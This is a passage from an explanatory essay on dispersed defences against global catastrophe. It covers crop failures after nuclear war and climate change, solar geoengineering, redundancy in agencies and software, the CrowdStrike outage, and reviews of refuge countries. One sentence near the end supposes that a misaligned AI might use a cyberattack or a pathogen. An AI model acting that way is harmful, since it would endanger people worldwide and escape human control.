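Particles from the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world's land by about 1.9°C in 1816, roughly as much as the smallest war in the simulations would cool cropland. Frost struck during the growing season in parts of Europe, the United States and China, and famines followed in several countries. Russia's harvests suffered less, and in 1817 Russian grain helped relieve the shortage in western Europe. Closing borders, which can keep out a virus, would not have prevented the cold and would have blocked these grain shipments.

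Imports worked because the harvest had not failed everywhere at once. The same would be true after the smallest war in the 2022 study, which would leave Russia's food supply almost unchanged. After a war that produced 27 million tonnes of soot, Russia would lose 83% of its food and need imports itself. The world would still grow enough to keep everyone alive if people wasted nothing and shared equally, but countries such as India and France would have to export food while their own people worried about going hungry.

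Any government could refuse to export food. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, several countries restricted exports to protect their own consumers, which made the shortage worse for importers. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a paper from NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, warns that even a limited nuclear war could overwhelm governments with rising food prices, failing power and water systems, and economic shocks. Independent governments would be free to protect their own supplies, and if enough of them did, people would starve even if the world still had enough food.

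## Climate change: what models and harvest records show about spreading the risk

Warming reduces harvests far more slowly than the sudden cold after a nuclear war would, but no country can keep it out, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere whichever country emits it. The harm is spread much less evenly. Stanford University (2025) reported a study projecting that, even with farmers' efforts to adapt, warming would lower global crop yields by 11% by 2100 if emissions fall quickly to net zero, and by 24% if they keep rising. Rice yields have an even chance of rising, because rice benefits from warmer nights, while yields of each of the other staples have a 70% to 90% chance of declining.

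The risks climate change poses to different regions are partly shared. They have a common cause, but in a given summer the weather can ruin the maize in Iowa and spare it in northern China.

### How much spreading farms smooths the harvest

Farming is fairly concentrated. Nine countries and regions, including the United States, China, Brazil and Europe, grew 56% of the world's wheat, 56% of its maize and 73% of its soybeans in 2012, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*. Even so, a good harvest in one region can make up for a bad one in another.

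Martin, Nia and Vos (2025), in *Global Food Security Impacts of Extreme Weather Events*, set out what this smoothing depends on: how much each region's harvest varies, how large its share of the total is, and how closely the regions' bad years coincide. Take *n* regions of equal size. If each harvest has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of its usual swing) and every pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total harvest is

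σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

If harvests in six regions each have a standard deviation of 10%, the world harvest has a standard deviation of 4.1% when the regions are independent, 5.8% when the correlation between them is 0.2, and 7.6% when it is 0.5.

Warming makes harvests vary more from year to year. *The Interaction Between Temperature Increase and Soil Moisture Stress*, a summary by the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, reports that this variation increases by about 7% per degree for maize and 19% for soybeans. If that happened equally everywhere, pooling harvests from six independent regions would still reduce the variation by about 60%. The reduction would be smaller if the regions' weather became more closely linked. A lower average yield in every region is worse, because no region then has a surplus to offset the loss.

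Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues (2018), in *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks*, estimated how often the four largest maize-producing countries would fall well short of today's average yield. The table gives the yearly probability for each country's most productive region.

| Loss compared with today's average | Recent climate | 2°C warmer | 4°C warmer |
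|---|---|---|---|
| United States, over 10% | 3.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| China, over 10% | 6.6% | 46.2% | 98.8% |
| Brazil, over 10% | 1.4% | 38.7% | 90.5% |
| Argentina, over 10% | 3.4% | 50.0% | 96.9% |
| All four, over 10% | Almost zero | 6.1% | 86.6% |
| All four, over 20% | Almost zero | Almost zero | 48.1% |

The joint figures assume that weather in the growing regions is independent, so the whole increase comes from the rising risk within each country. With 2°C of warming, spreading production still helps a great deal. Brazil alone has a 39% chance of a loss over 10%, but there is only a 6% chance that all four countries will lose that much at the same time. With 4°C, these chances are 90% and 87%, and spreading production achieves almost nothing. In the earlier formula, *p*ⁿ approaches 1 as *p* does, even without shared shocks.

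These estimates are pessimistic in that they leave out the possibility of breeding more heat-tolerant maize. They also measure warming from the recent climate rather than from pre-industrial times, so their 2°C is hotter than the 2°C governments usually discuss. However, if bad weather tends to strike the four countries together, the joint probability at 2°C would be higher than 6%, though it could not exceed Brazil's 39%.

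### Droughts in several regions at once

Newer studies simulate the weather in all the regions together instead of assuming that each region's weather is independent. *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026) uses many runs of six climate models to follow soil moisture in the maize lands of Argentina, Brazil, China, Europe, India and the United States. A drought counts as "record-shattering" if the share of the world's maize area under drought exceeds the old record by at least 5%. The estimated chance of at least one between 2026 and 2099 is 52% on an intermediate emissions path and 60% on a high one, seven to eleven times what it would be if soils were not drying. The models' estimates for the intermediate path range from 32% to 80%.

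About 73% of these global droughts on the intermediate path came from several moderately severe droughts in the same year, with no single region breaking its own record by such a margin. A country prepared only for its own worst drought could therefore face a world shortage while its own fields were in tolerable condition. Most of the added risk comes from drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States, while Argentina, China and India show little drying, so where the farms are matters more here than how many regions have them. Li and colleagues suggest strengthening production in Argentina, China and India as a buffer.

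Hamburg Business' *University of Hamburg presents latest findings on climate change* (2025) reports that at 2°C of warming, heat and drought would strike four or more of the main maize regions together about once every 14 years. *The Future of Hot-Dry Events in the World's Breadbasket Regions* (Dietz, Baehr and Borchert, 2024), an earlier account of this work, describes 50 runs of a single climate model. Repeated runs show how much chance weather affects the results, but not how much the results would differ in other models.

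Climate models disagree widely about how often drought will strike the main growing regions. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 models at 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Before industrialization, drought by its definition struck these regions in 20% of years. At 2°C, the average frequency stays at 20% in some models and exceeds 70% in others, and ten of the models give results well beyond the average projection for 4°C. If droughts in five regions were independent, the chance of all five having one in the same year would be 0.03% at a frequency of 20% and 17% at a frequency of 70%. Nobody yet knows which models are right, and Bevacqua and colleagues want researchers to check whether the extreme ones are physically plausible.

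Drought also does not always cause a harvest to fail, and definitions of failure vary. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk of maize failing in several major regions at the same time rises from 6% to 54% at 2°C of warming. But the accompanying loss is at most 19.8 million tonnes, about 2% of the average harvest that Tigchelaar and colleagues report.

Actual harvests have so far become steadier. Martin and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Chen and others, which found that sudden yield losses in the main growing regions became less frequent over six decades. Losses due to climate fell for wheat and soybeans and stayed about level for maize, while losses from pests, disease and poor management fell faster. Scenarios based on past bad years also produce modest global shortfalls of 12% for maize, 6% for wheat and 4% for rice. This record is good evidence that dispersed farming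 has worked, but it comes from a cooler climate than the one the models describe.

### Why distant regions have bad summers together

Regions on different continents share winds and oceans. The jet stream, a fast current of air high above the ground, sometimes bends into large waves called Rossby waves. Ridges of high pressure can then sit over several regions for days or weeks, bringing heat and keeping rain away. Castillo Bautista, Gaetani and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale drivers of compounding hot and dry events in three breadbasket regions*, found these patterns behind widespread hot and dry spells in summers from 1960 to 2020.

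The worst months nevertheless fell in different years. Combined heat and drought covered 47% of the North American region in June 1988, 22% of the East Asian region in July 2000, and 21% of Europe and the Mediterranean in August 2003. The study removed the slow warming trend from its data, so its results don't show how warming may change the weather.

Sea temperatures also link harvests in different regions. In 1983 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affected several growing regions and left world maize supplies 20% short. Happé, Hamed and colleagues (2026), in *Climate fingerprints of Multi-Crop Multi-Breadbasket failures*, connect failures of several crops with the opposite phase, La Niña, and find that the sea temperatures associated with such failures are becoming more frequent. Climate models often reproduce these trends badly. Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues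 (2023), in *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated*, reach a similar conclusion about the jet stream. The correlation between regions is therefore one of the least certain inputs, and the models may underestimate it.

### What trade can offset

Martin and colleagues simulated a 25% fall in farm productivity in two different parts of the world.

| Effect in the first year | North America and Europe hit | South Asia and eastern and southern Africa hit |
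|---|---|---|
| World crop production | −2.9% | −3.3% |
| World food prices | +11.2% | +5.6% |
| Undernourished share of the world's people | +0.2 points | +2.0 points |

North America and Europe account for 23% of the world's farm production, so the loss there alone would cut the total by more than 5%. Extra planting and effort elsewhere offset about half of this loss. The second shock reduces the world's food by nearly the same amount and raises prices less, but leaves about 160 million more people undernourished. Many of them are farmers who lose their income in the same season that food prices rise. Dispersed farms protect the world's total supply, but people need money to buy food from the places that still have it.

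The simulation left out export bans, and including them would make the results worse. Around the time of the 2007–2008 rice crisis, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine banned maize exports. Tigchelaar and colleagues cite an estimate that such trade policies caused about a ninth of the 83% rise in the maize price.

A drought may hit both a country and the neighbour that supplies it. In 2007 Lesotho lost 40% of its maize harvest while South Africa, its neighbour, had a second poor year and prices there rose by 41%. A fifth of Lesotho's people needed emergency aid. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) identifies reliance on imports and output per person as the main influences on how well a country's food supply withstands such shocks.

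### Where people could live

Crops and people can move only if there is somewhere suitable to go. In *Future of the human climate niche* (2020), Xu, Kohler and colleagues found that people have lived mostly within the same narrow range of climates for 6,000 years, with the greatest concentration where the yearly average temperature is about 11°C to 15°C. Places with an average above 29°C covered 0.8% of the world's land, mainly in the Sahara, but would cover 19% by 2070 with high emissions. In *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (2023), Lenton, Xu and colleagues estimated that about 2.7°C of warming would leave 22% to 39% of humanity outside the historical range by the end of the century if nobody moved.

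People living outside that range may still be able to survive. Large populations already live in hot cities, and the historical pattern also reflects soils, trade and where farming began. The studies are better evidence of how many people will face conditions with little precedent than of how many will have to leave. Combined heat and drought has already become more common. Between 2001 and 2020, the average patch of land had about four such events a year, twice the pre-industrial rate, according to AGU's *Much of humanity may face hot-dry extremes five times more often*.

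Cooler countries may not be safe refuges either. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and helps keep north-western Europe mild. Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts in national land use and food production in Great Britain after a climate tipping point*, simulated its collapse. The share of British land suitable for crops fell from 32% to 7%, mainly because the climate became too dry, although irrigation could prevent much of the loss at high cost. A collapse would also shift tropical rain belts, harming West Africa at the same time as Europe. Scientists disagree about how likely a collapse is. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions, and the circulation weakened in all of them but did not stop completely in any.

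The people with the most reason to leave often cannot afford to. *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility* (Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey, 2022) projects that climate damage would reduce emigration among the world's poorest people by more than 10% by 2100, because it would use up the money they need for the journey. Border controls stop others. Moving crops can also require extra farmland. *Widespread land-use change may be caused by adaptation to climate-induced yield reductions* notes that its estimates of how much may be too low, because they omit drought, extreme heat and pests.

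### Independent governments and a shared atmosphere

Independent governments are well placed to adapt, since a sea wall or a new seed variety mainly benefits the place that pays for it. *No Place to Hide?* reports that during a cold period in the sixth century, societies with decentralized decision-making and broad political participation tended to fare better. This correlation comes from a few ancient cases, but it is what one would expect when the problem differs from place to place.

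Cutting emissions is different, because the benefit goes to everyone. If one of fifty countries spends $1 on a cut that prevents $10 of damage worldwide, and all fifty benefit equally, that country gets back 20 cents. It loses by acting, even though the world gains.

The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied to this reasoning in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). A polycentric system has many decision-making centres at different levels, none of which controls the rest. Ostrom argued that cities, states and firms also gain locally from cutting emissions, through cleaner air and lower fuel bills. She added that small groups can build trust and test policies that others then copy. She did not think local action was enough, and warned that emissions could move to places with weaker rules.

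The evidence supports both Ostrom's hope and her warning. In 2009 a group of north-eastern American states began capping emissions from power stations without waiting for a national law. *Why have greenhouse emissions in RGGI states declined?* (Murray and Maniloff, 2015) estimated that emissions there would have been 24% higher without the programme. But *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) found that power stations in surrounding states generated more as a result. Solar power supports Ostrom's hope more strongly. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) traces the fall in prices to American research, German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing, which no central authority had coordinated. Such efforts have lowered expected warming, but not close to the agreed limits. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C this century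 under existing policies.

### If one country dims the sun

A government that finds warming intolerable could try to cool the planet on its own by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. In *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment*, Smith and Wagner (2018) estimated the average cost at about $2.25 billion a year, which dozens of countries could afford. The country that wants the most cooling can therefore impose its choice on the rest, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the "free driver" problem. Bostrom and colleagues used the same example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. However, other governments could respond with sanctions or force, and the country would have to keep spraying for years.

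The effects would extend beyond its borders. *Asymmetric forcing from stratospheric aerosols impacts Sahelian rainfall* (Haywood, Jones and colleagues, 2013) found that in simulations, particles released only in the Northern Hemisphere caused drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The paper also noted that large northern volcanic eruptions had preceded three of the four driest Sahel summers between 1900 and 2010.

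Stopping solar geoengineering suddenly would be dangerous too, because the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. Dispersal could make a sudden stop less likely. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argued that a few powerful countries with spare equipment could keep a programme going through all but the most extreme catastrophes. Countries independent enough to start without others' consent could also continue if another country's programme failed.

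### Extinction or weaker defences

Heat alone is unlikely to kill everyone. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors, and that 11°C to 12°C would extend these conditions to where most people now live. Later laboratory tests suggest that the human limit is lower than Sherwood and Huber assumed. But high ground and high latitudes would remain habitable even if warming far exceeded current projections, and people would have decades to reach them.

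*Climate Endgame*, by Luke Kemp and colleagues, accepts that extinction is unlikely but argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. Warming could help start wars or epidemics, cause several vital systems to fail together, and leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster. In a reply, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie objected that climate research already relies too heavily on emissions scenarios that no longer look plausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that severe outcomes do not require extreme emissions, since the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

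The critics are right about emissions, and arguments for catastrophe that depend on warming of 4°C or more by 2100 have become weaker. But the results of Bevacqua and colleagues support Kemp's answer, because some models project worse drought at 2°C than the models project on average at 4°C. Neither side has shown how such droughts would lead to global collapse, and there is much less evidence on the intermediate steps, from hunger to unrest to war, than on harvests.

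The claim that climate change would make other catastrophes more dangerous is easier to defend. Countries that have used up their grain reserves in a run of droughts would enter a nuclear winter or a pandemic with less food and more reason to restrict exports. In the three-layer defence model, that would raise *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, even if heat and drought themselves never killed more than a small share of humanity.

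## Case studies of independent governments and backup systems

Failures of public agencies, backup machines and computer programs help researchers test whether separate institutions fail independently. These failures happen often enough to study, whereas nobody can count how often civilizations fail together.

### The case for overlapping agencies

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments should have spare capacity, as aircraft do. He opened with the story of an airliner he was on that made an emergency landing because of rudder trouble. The pilot told him afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for the damage. Administrative reformers wanted to abolish duplication by giving each task to a single agency. Landau objected that such a government would work only if every agency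 were perfectly reliable.

He mainly argued that independent backups raise reliability much faster than they raise cost. A blog post on his paper, Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time. Without backups, the process succeeds 37% of the time. With one independent backup of the same quality for each step, it succeeds 99% of the time, for roughly double the cost.

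Landau also thought that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Two agencies doing the same job can compare results. The US Defense Department, for instance, was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch. The price looked excessive only after SpaceX built a rocket that could reach orbit for under $100 million.

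Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, blamed the pursuit of efficiency for removing such protection. Chrysler had stopped keeping stocks of parts at its car plants to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. A country that imports its fuel or medicines and keeps no reserve is vulnerable to supply interruptions in the same way.

### How backups can backfire

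After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to add guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less safe. Backups can share a hidden cause of failure, people relax when they know someone else is also watching, and organizations take greater risks once they feel protected.

Sagan illustrated the hidden cause with jet engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, as a fire might. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing and the aircraft can fly on one, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine and 8.2% with two, but 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777. A safety device can also cause an accident directly. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, one broke off and blocked the flow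 of coolant to the core, according to Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

Backups can also fail together because of an external cause. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash near Jakarta, and all four engines stopped. They restarted after the aircraft left the cloud, and the crew landed safely. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguished failures that one part induces in another from failures with a common external cause, and argued that Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. An extra engine makes a fire more likely, but it does not make the aircraft more likely to meet ash. Similarly, an extra refuge seldom causes the disaster that destroys it, but an extra government with missiles might cause one.

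Some of the evidence that people relax comes from research on the bystander effect, which Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* cites in support of Sagan. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 84%, which is no better than the 85% for a lone listener.

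Sagan's example of greater risk-taking is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings, a main one and a backup, sealed a joint in the booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, warned that the cold might keep the main ring from sealing. Four of the company's senior managers first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold made both rings less resilient, and the shuttle exploded.

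Other explanations exist. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat known defects as normal, and Landau and Chisholm blamed NASA's shift towards efficiency. One manager later recalled the group asking what would happen if the main ring failed, and answering that the second would seal the joint. This recollection supports Sagan's account but does not rule out the others.

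Whether backups do harm overall depends on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's examples, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replaces the fixed loss with a proportional one. The table shows how effective the whole force would be.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
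|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn had no public data showing which column was most accurate, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He added that a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, so that no guard can betray the site alone. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among twenty would make little difference.

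Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported Sagan's arguments about shared causes of failure and relaxed effort. Greater risk-taking did not backfire by itself, but it made the site more vulnerable to traitors. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they are consistent but does not show how real guards behave.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software allows a more direct test, because many people can write the same program and researchers can run every version on the same inputs. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write versions of a program, and the computer accepts the answer that most versions give. The method should be very reliable if the programmers make different mistakes.

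In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

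The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

If the programs fail independently, their separate failure rates predict how often two or more will fail on the same input. Multiplying the 27 probabilities of success gives the probability that no program fails, P₀. A similar calculation gives the probability that exactly one fails, P₁. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁.

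If the programs had failed independently, their measured failure rates would have produced about 126 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Chance would usually move the expected number by about 11 in either direction, so the excess was roughly 100 times that variation. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The two universities were 3,000 miles apart, yet programs from both were involved in the shared failures. Several students misunderstood the same piece of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which will be 0° or 180° if they do, but more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The specification had not caused either mistake.

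Yet backups written by separate programmers still made the system roughly 17 times as reliable. One program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 40.

The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They said that the programs were small, that students had written them casually, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair of these was identical.

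In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had given their own programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed much of the method and left little room for variety. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

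Knight and Leveson have the stronger case, since their critics had published no statistical test that supported independence. They did not claim that their result held for every program, and much larger systems may behave differently. Years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described the question as open in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method, though AI models may share errors too.

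### One update, 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage shows how a shared supplier can connect seemingly unrelated organizations. The security software company released a routine update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made computers crash, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines that hospitals and airlines needed for their daily work.

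CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July.

The organizations were institutionally dispersed, with separate owners and budgets in many countries, but they had all let one company change their computers at the same time.

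Releasing the update in stages would have been the cheapest way to limit the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited for reports, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages, although this means customers wait longer for protection against new attacks.

Using different software would also have helped. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. A hospital with both Windows and Linux machines would have benefited only if it could do its essential work on the Linux ones. Running two systems costs more and gives attackers two sets of weaknesses.

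The last defence was to work without computers. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, which was slow but kept passengers moving. Of these measures, only manual methods would help if every computer failed, but they depend on staff who still know how to use them.

### Societies in the sixth-century cold

Large volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 dimmed the sun and began a cold period that historians call the Late Antique Little Ice Age. Some researchers use this period as a stand-in for nuclear winter. *No Place to Hide?* reports that, in their comparison, societies tended to do better if many people took part in politics, leaders shared authority, and information passed between equals as well as up and down a hierarchy.

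Of the review's 152 documents, 75 came from a database search and 77 came from invited specialists, who drew on their own knowledge without common search rules. The review included a factor if even one document linked it to resilience. This is a reasonable way to collect possible causes, but it cannot show how often political participation helped or made no difference.

Researchers can compare only historical societies that left enough evidence of both their politics and their fate, and those may not be typical. Neighbouring societies traded and copied one another, so they are not fully separate cases. Plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, which makes it hard to distinguish the effects of cold from those of disease. Prosperity may also have helped societies both share power and survive bad harvests.

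Broad participation is also different from independence between governments, since a single national government can consult its citizens widely and independent states can all be dictatorships. The comparison suggests that people with local knowledge should have a say in disaster response, but it does not show that several governments would do better than one. The review even lists a clear hierarchy between levels of government as something that makes coordination easier.

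Some modern evidence supports the value of participation. During Covid-19, more democratic island nations ran more effective border controls and had fewer deaths. The review suggests that people there may have trusted the rules more, though the same countries may have had other advantages.

### Europe's rival states

*No Place to Hide?* cites research that links Europe's political division to greater innovation in farming than in more centralized systems. Economic historians such as Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr have argued more broadly that no European ruler could stop a new idea everywhere, because an inventor or dissident rejected by one state could try another. Christopher Columbus, for example, failed to win support in Portugal but found it in Spain. When China's government ended the country's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese state could continue them.

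Discovery among Europe's independent states was a best-shot task, in which one success is enough, but only if it can spread. Books, letters and refugees crossed Europe's borders, so a discovery in one state soon became available to its rivals. Completely isolated states would have had to make every discovery themselves.

The same rivalry produced frequent wars. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 killed several million people, mostly in central Europe. Rivalry also drove improvements in guns and warships, which helped Europeans conquer other continents, so people elsewhere suffered much of the harm.

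Europe is also only one case. Printing and gunpowder appeared in a united China under the Tang dynasty, and political division has not made every region inventive. Even if rivalry did speed up European progress, governments now have nuclear weapons, and the harm from a single war could far outweigh the gains from centuries of competition.

### What makes institutions independent

Separate names, buildings and budgets are poor evidence that institutions will fail independently, because the institutions may still share inputs. Two hospitals with their own generators can both lose power if the generators depend on the same fuel depot. Landau and Chisholm recommended that public organizations borrow fault tree analysis from engineering. An analyst starts with the failure to avoid, such as the loss of power in both hospitals, and works backwards through its possible causes. A cause that appears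 on both hospitals' branches of the tree is shared. In the beta-factor model, removing a shared cause lowers the part of the risk that extra sites cannot reduce.

Designs need to differ in the ways that matter for the hazard. The six programs in the critics' experiment were written in six different programming languages but used largely the same methods. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers search for ways in which all the units could fail and change the designs to prevent those failures. A government that wanted two independent forecasts of an epidemic could likewise require two teams to use different data and methods, instead of hoping they would choose different ones.

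People in separate organizations can make the same mistake, as the students at the two universities did. Recruiting from different professions may reduce this, but one of the most experienced programmers in the experiment made errors that overlapped with a beginner's. Landau and Chisholm therefore wanted independent experts whose only task was to look for failures. Giving each expert sole responsibility for one check would also reduce the temptation to leave the work to others.

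Finally, an independent institution needs the authority to refuse. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of its main program, but not the type of update that crashed their computers. In 1919, by contrast, several Australian states closed their borders against the wishes of the national government and delayed the arrival of influenza by months.

Refusal is safest when stopping does little harm. Two separately written programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden. If their outputs differed, the signals turned red and the trains waited, which was inconvenient but safe. If a country refuses to export grain after a nuclear war, the people who depend on it for food cannot safely wait.

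## Reviews and forecasts that compare the hazards

Most studies of refuges examine a single hazard, but a country faces every hazard from the same location. *No Place to Hide?* was the first review to assess which places would cope best with many hazards. It covers seven, in three groups. Nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts can darken the sky. Solar storms, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses can disable electricity grids and most of the industry that relies on them. Pandemics make up the third group.

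The review's seven hazards do not include misaligned AI, and climate change appears only as a trend that could make other disasters worse. The database search would have found a paper on existential risk from AI only if the paper also mentioned a subject such as nuclear weapons or pandemics. The review's conclusions about safe places therefore do not extend to misaligned AI, even though such a system might use a cyberattack or a pathogen.

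### Counting factors and countries

The search returned 3,200 records. One reviewer read the titles and abstracts and kept 551. Three reviewers skimmed those and kept the 147 that at least one of them thought relevant. Full reading cut these to 75, which the review combined with suggestions from invited specialists.

To compare countries, the reviewers recorded each one that a document named as resilient or vulnerable. They also added countries that they judged resilient for having the qualities the documents recommend. With these additions, only Australia, New Zealand and Japan showed resilience in all three groups of hazards. The documents themselves named only Australia as resilient in all three.

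These counts partly measure how much attention a country has received. Many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand come from a small group of researchers that includes Matt Boyd, who also worked on the review. New Zealand also has a long list of recorded weaknesses because it has received so much attention. Because one mention was enough to include a factor, a speculative remark could count as much as a careful measurement. The review presents its country results as illustrations, not a ranking. A separate international survey, the World Risk Poll, also rated Australia and New Zealand as very resilient, but it gave low scores to Argentina and Uruguay, which the review regards as promising.

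### Isolation against industry

Four qualities recur across the hazards: isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government and decentralization. No country has all of them, partly because some are hard to combine.

A remote island can close its borders in a pandemic and may escape attack in a nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, however, it would need factories as well as farms. Paper mills and breweries could switch to making emergency food, and plants that refine cooking oil could make biodiesel. Small, remote countries tend to have few such factories, and most of the world's industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would be coldest.

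Building more industry would help the island in that disaster but could expose it to another. Modern factories depend on digital controls and long supply chains, which a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse could break. The island would then also be far from anyone who could help. The countries that the review discusses most favourably combine these qualities in different ways:

| Country | Advantages | Weaknesses |
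|---|---|---|
| Australia | Large food surplus, varied climates, coal and gas | Alliance with the United States, imported fuel and medicines, droughts and fires |
| New Zealand | Remote, grows ample food, makes nitrogen fertilizer | Small industrial base, active volcanoes |
| Japan | Large industrial base, can forecast solar storms | Heavy dependence on trade, ageing population |
| Switzerland | Hydropower, good health care, partly protected infrastructure | Small, dependent on trade, close to likely targets |
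| Iceland | Island, experience with volcanoes | Far north, very small economy |

Australia does best across the widest range of hazards because it is remote and fairly industrial. The best location within Australia depends on the disaster. The reviewers suggest that Tasmania could serve as a refuge within the country if sunlight failed, but they also list it among the places most exposed to solar storms.

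Technology involves similar trade-offs. Europe's national grids can support one another, but the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that links between grids can also be a weakness. Ukraine was able to run its grid by hand after Russian cyberattacks, but this might not be possible with a more modern grid. Small farms that use little fertilizer would lose less of their harvest if industry collapsed, but they produce less food to begin with.

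The reviewers recommend decentralization as a policy with few such drawbacks, but they also list a conflict between decentralization and central coordination that affects every hazard. They use the term for separate food stores, sections of a grid that can run alone, and local decision-making. The case is strongest for the stores and grids, because the reviewers do not weigh the chance that an extra independent government might start a war.

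The review also concludes that even Australia would need trade, and that governments should negotiate the terms before a catastrophe. In *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, Wild reports similar advice from Denkenberger, who researches emergency food supplies and included coordinated trade among the preparations that regions need.

### From catastrophe to extinction

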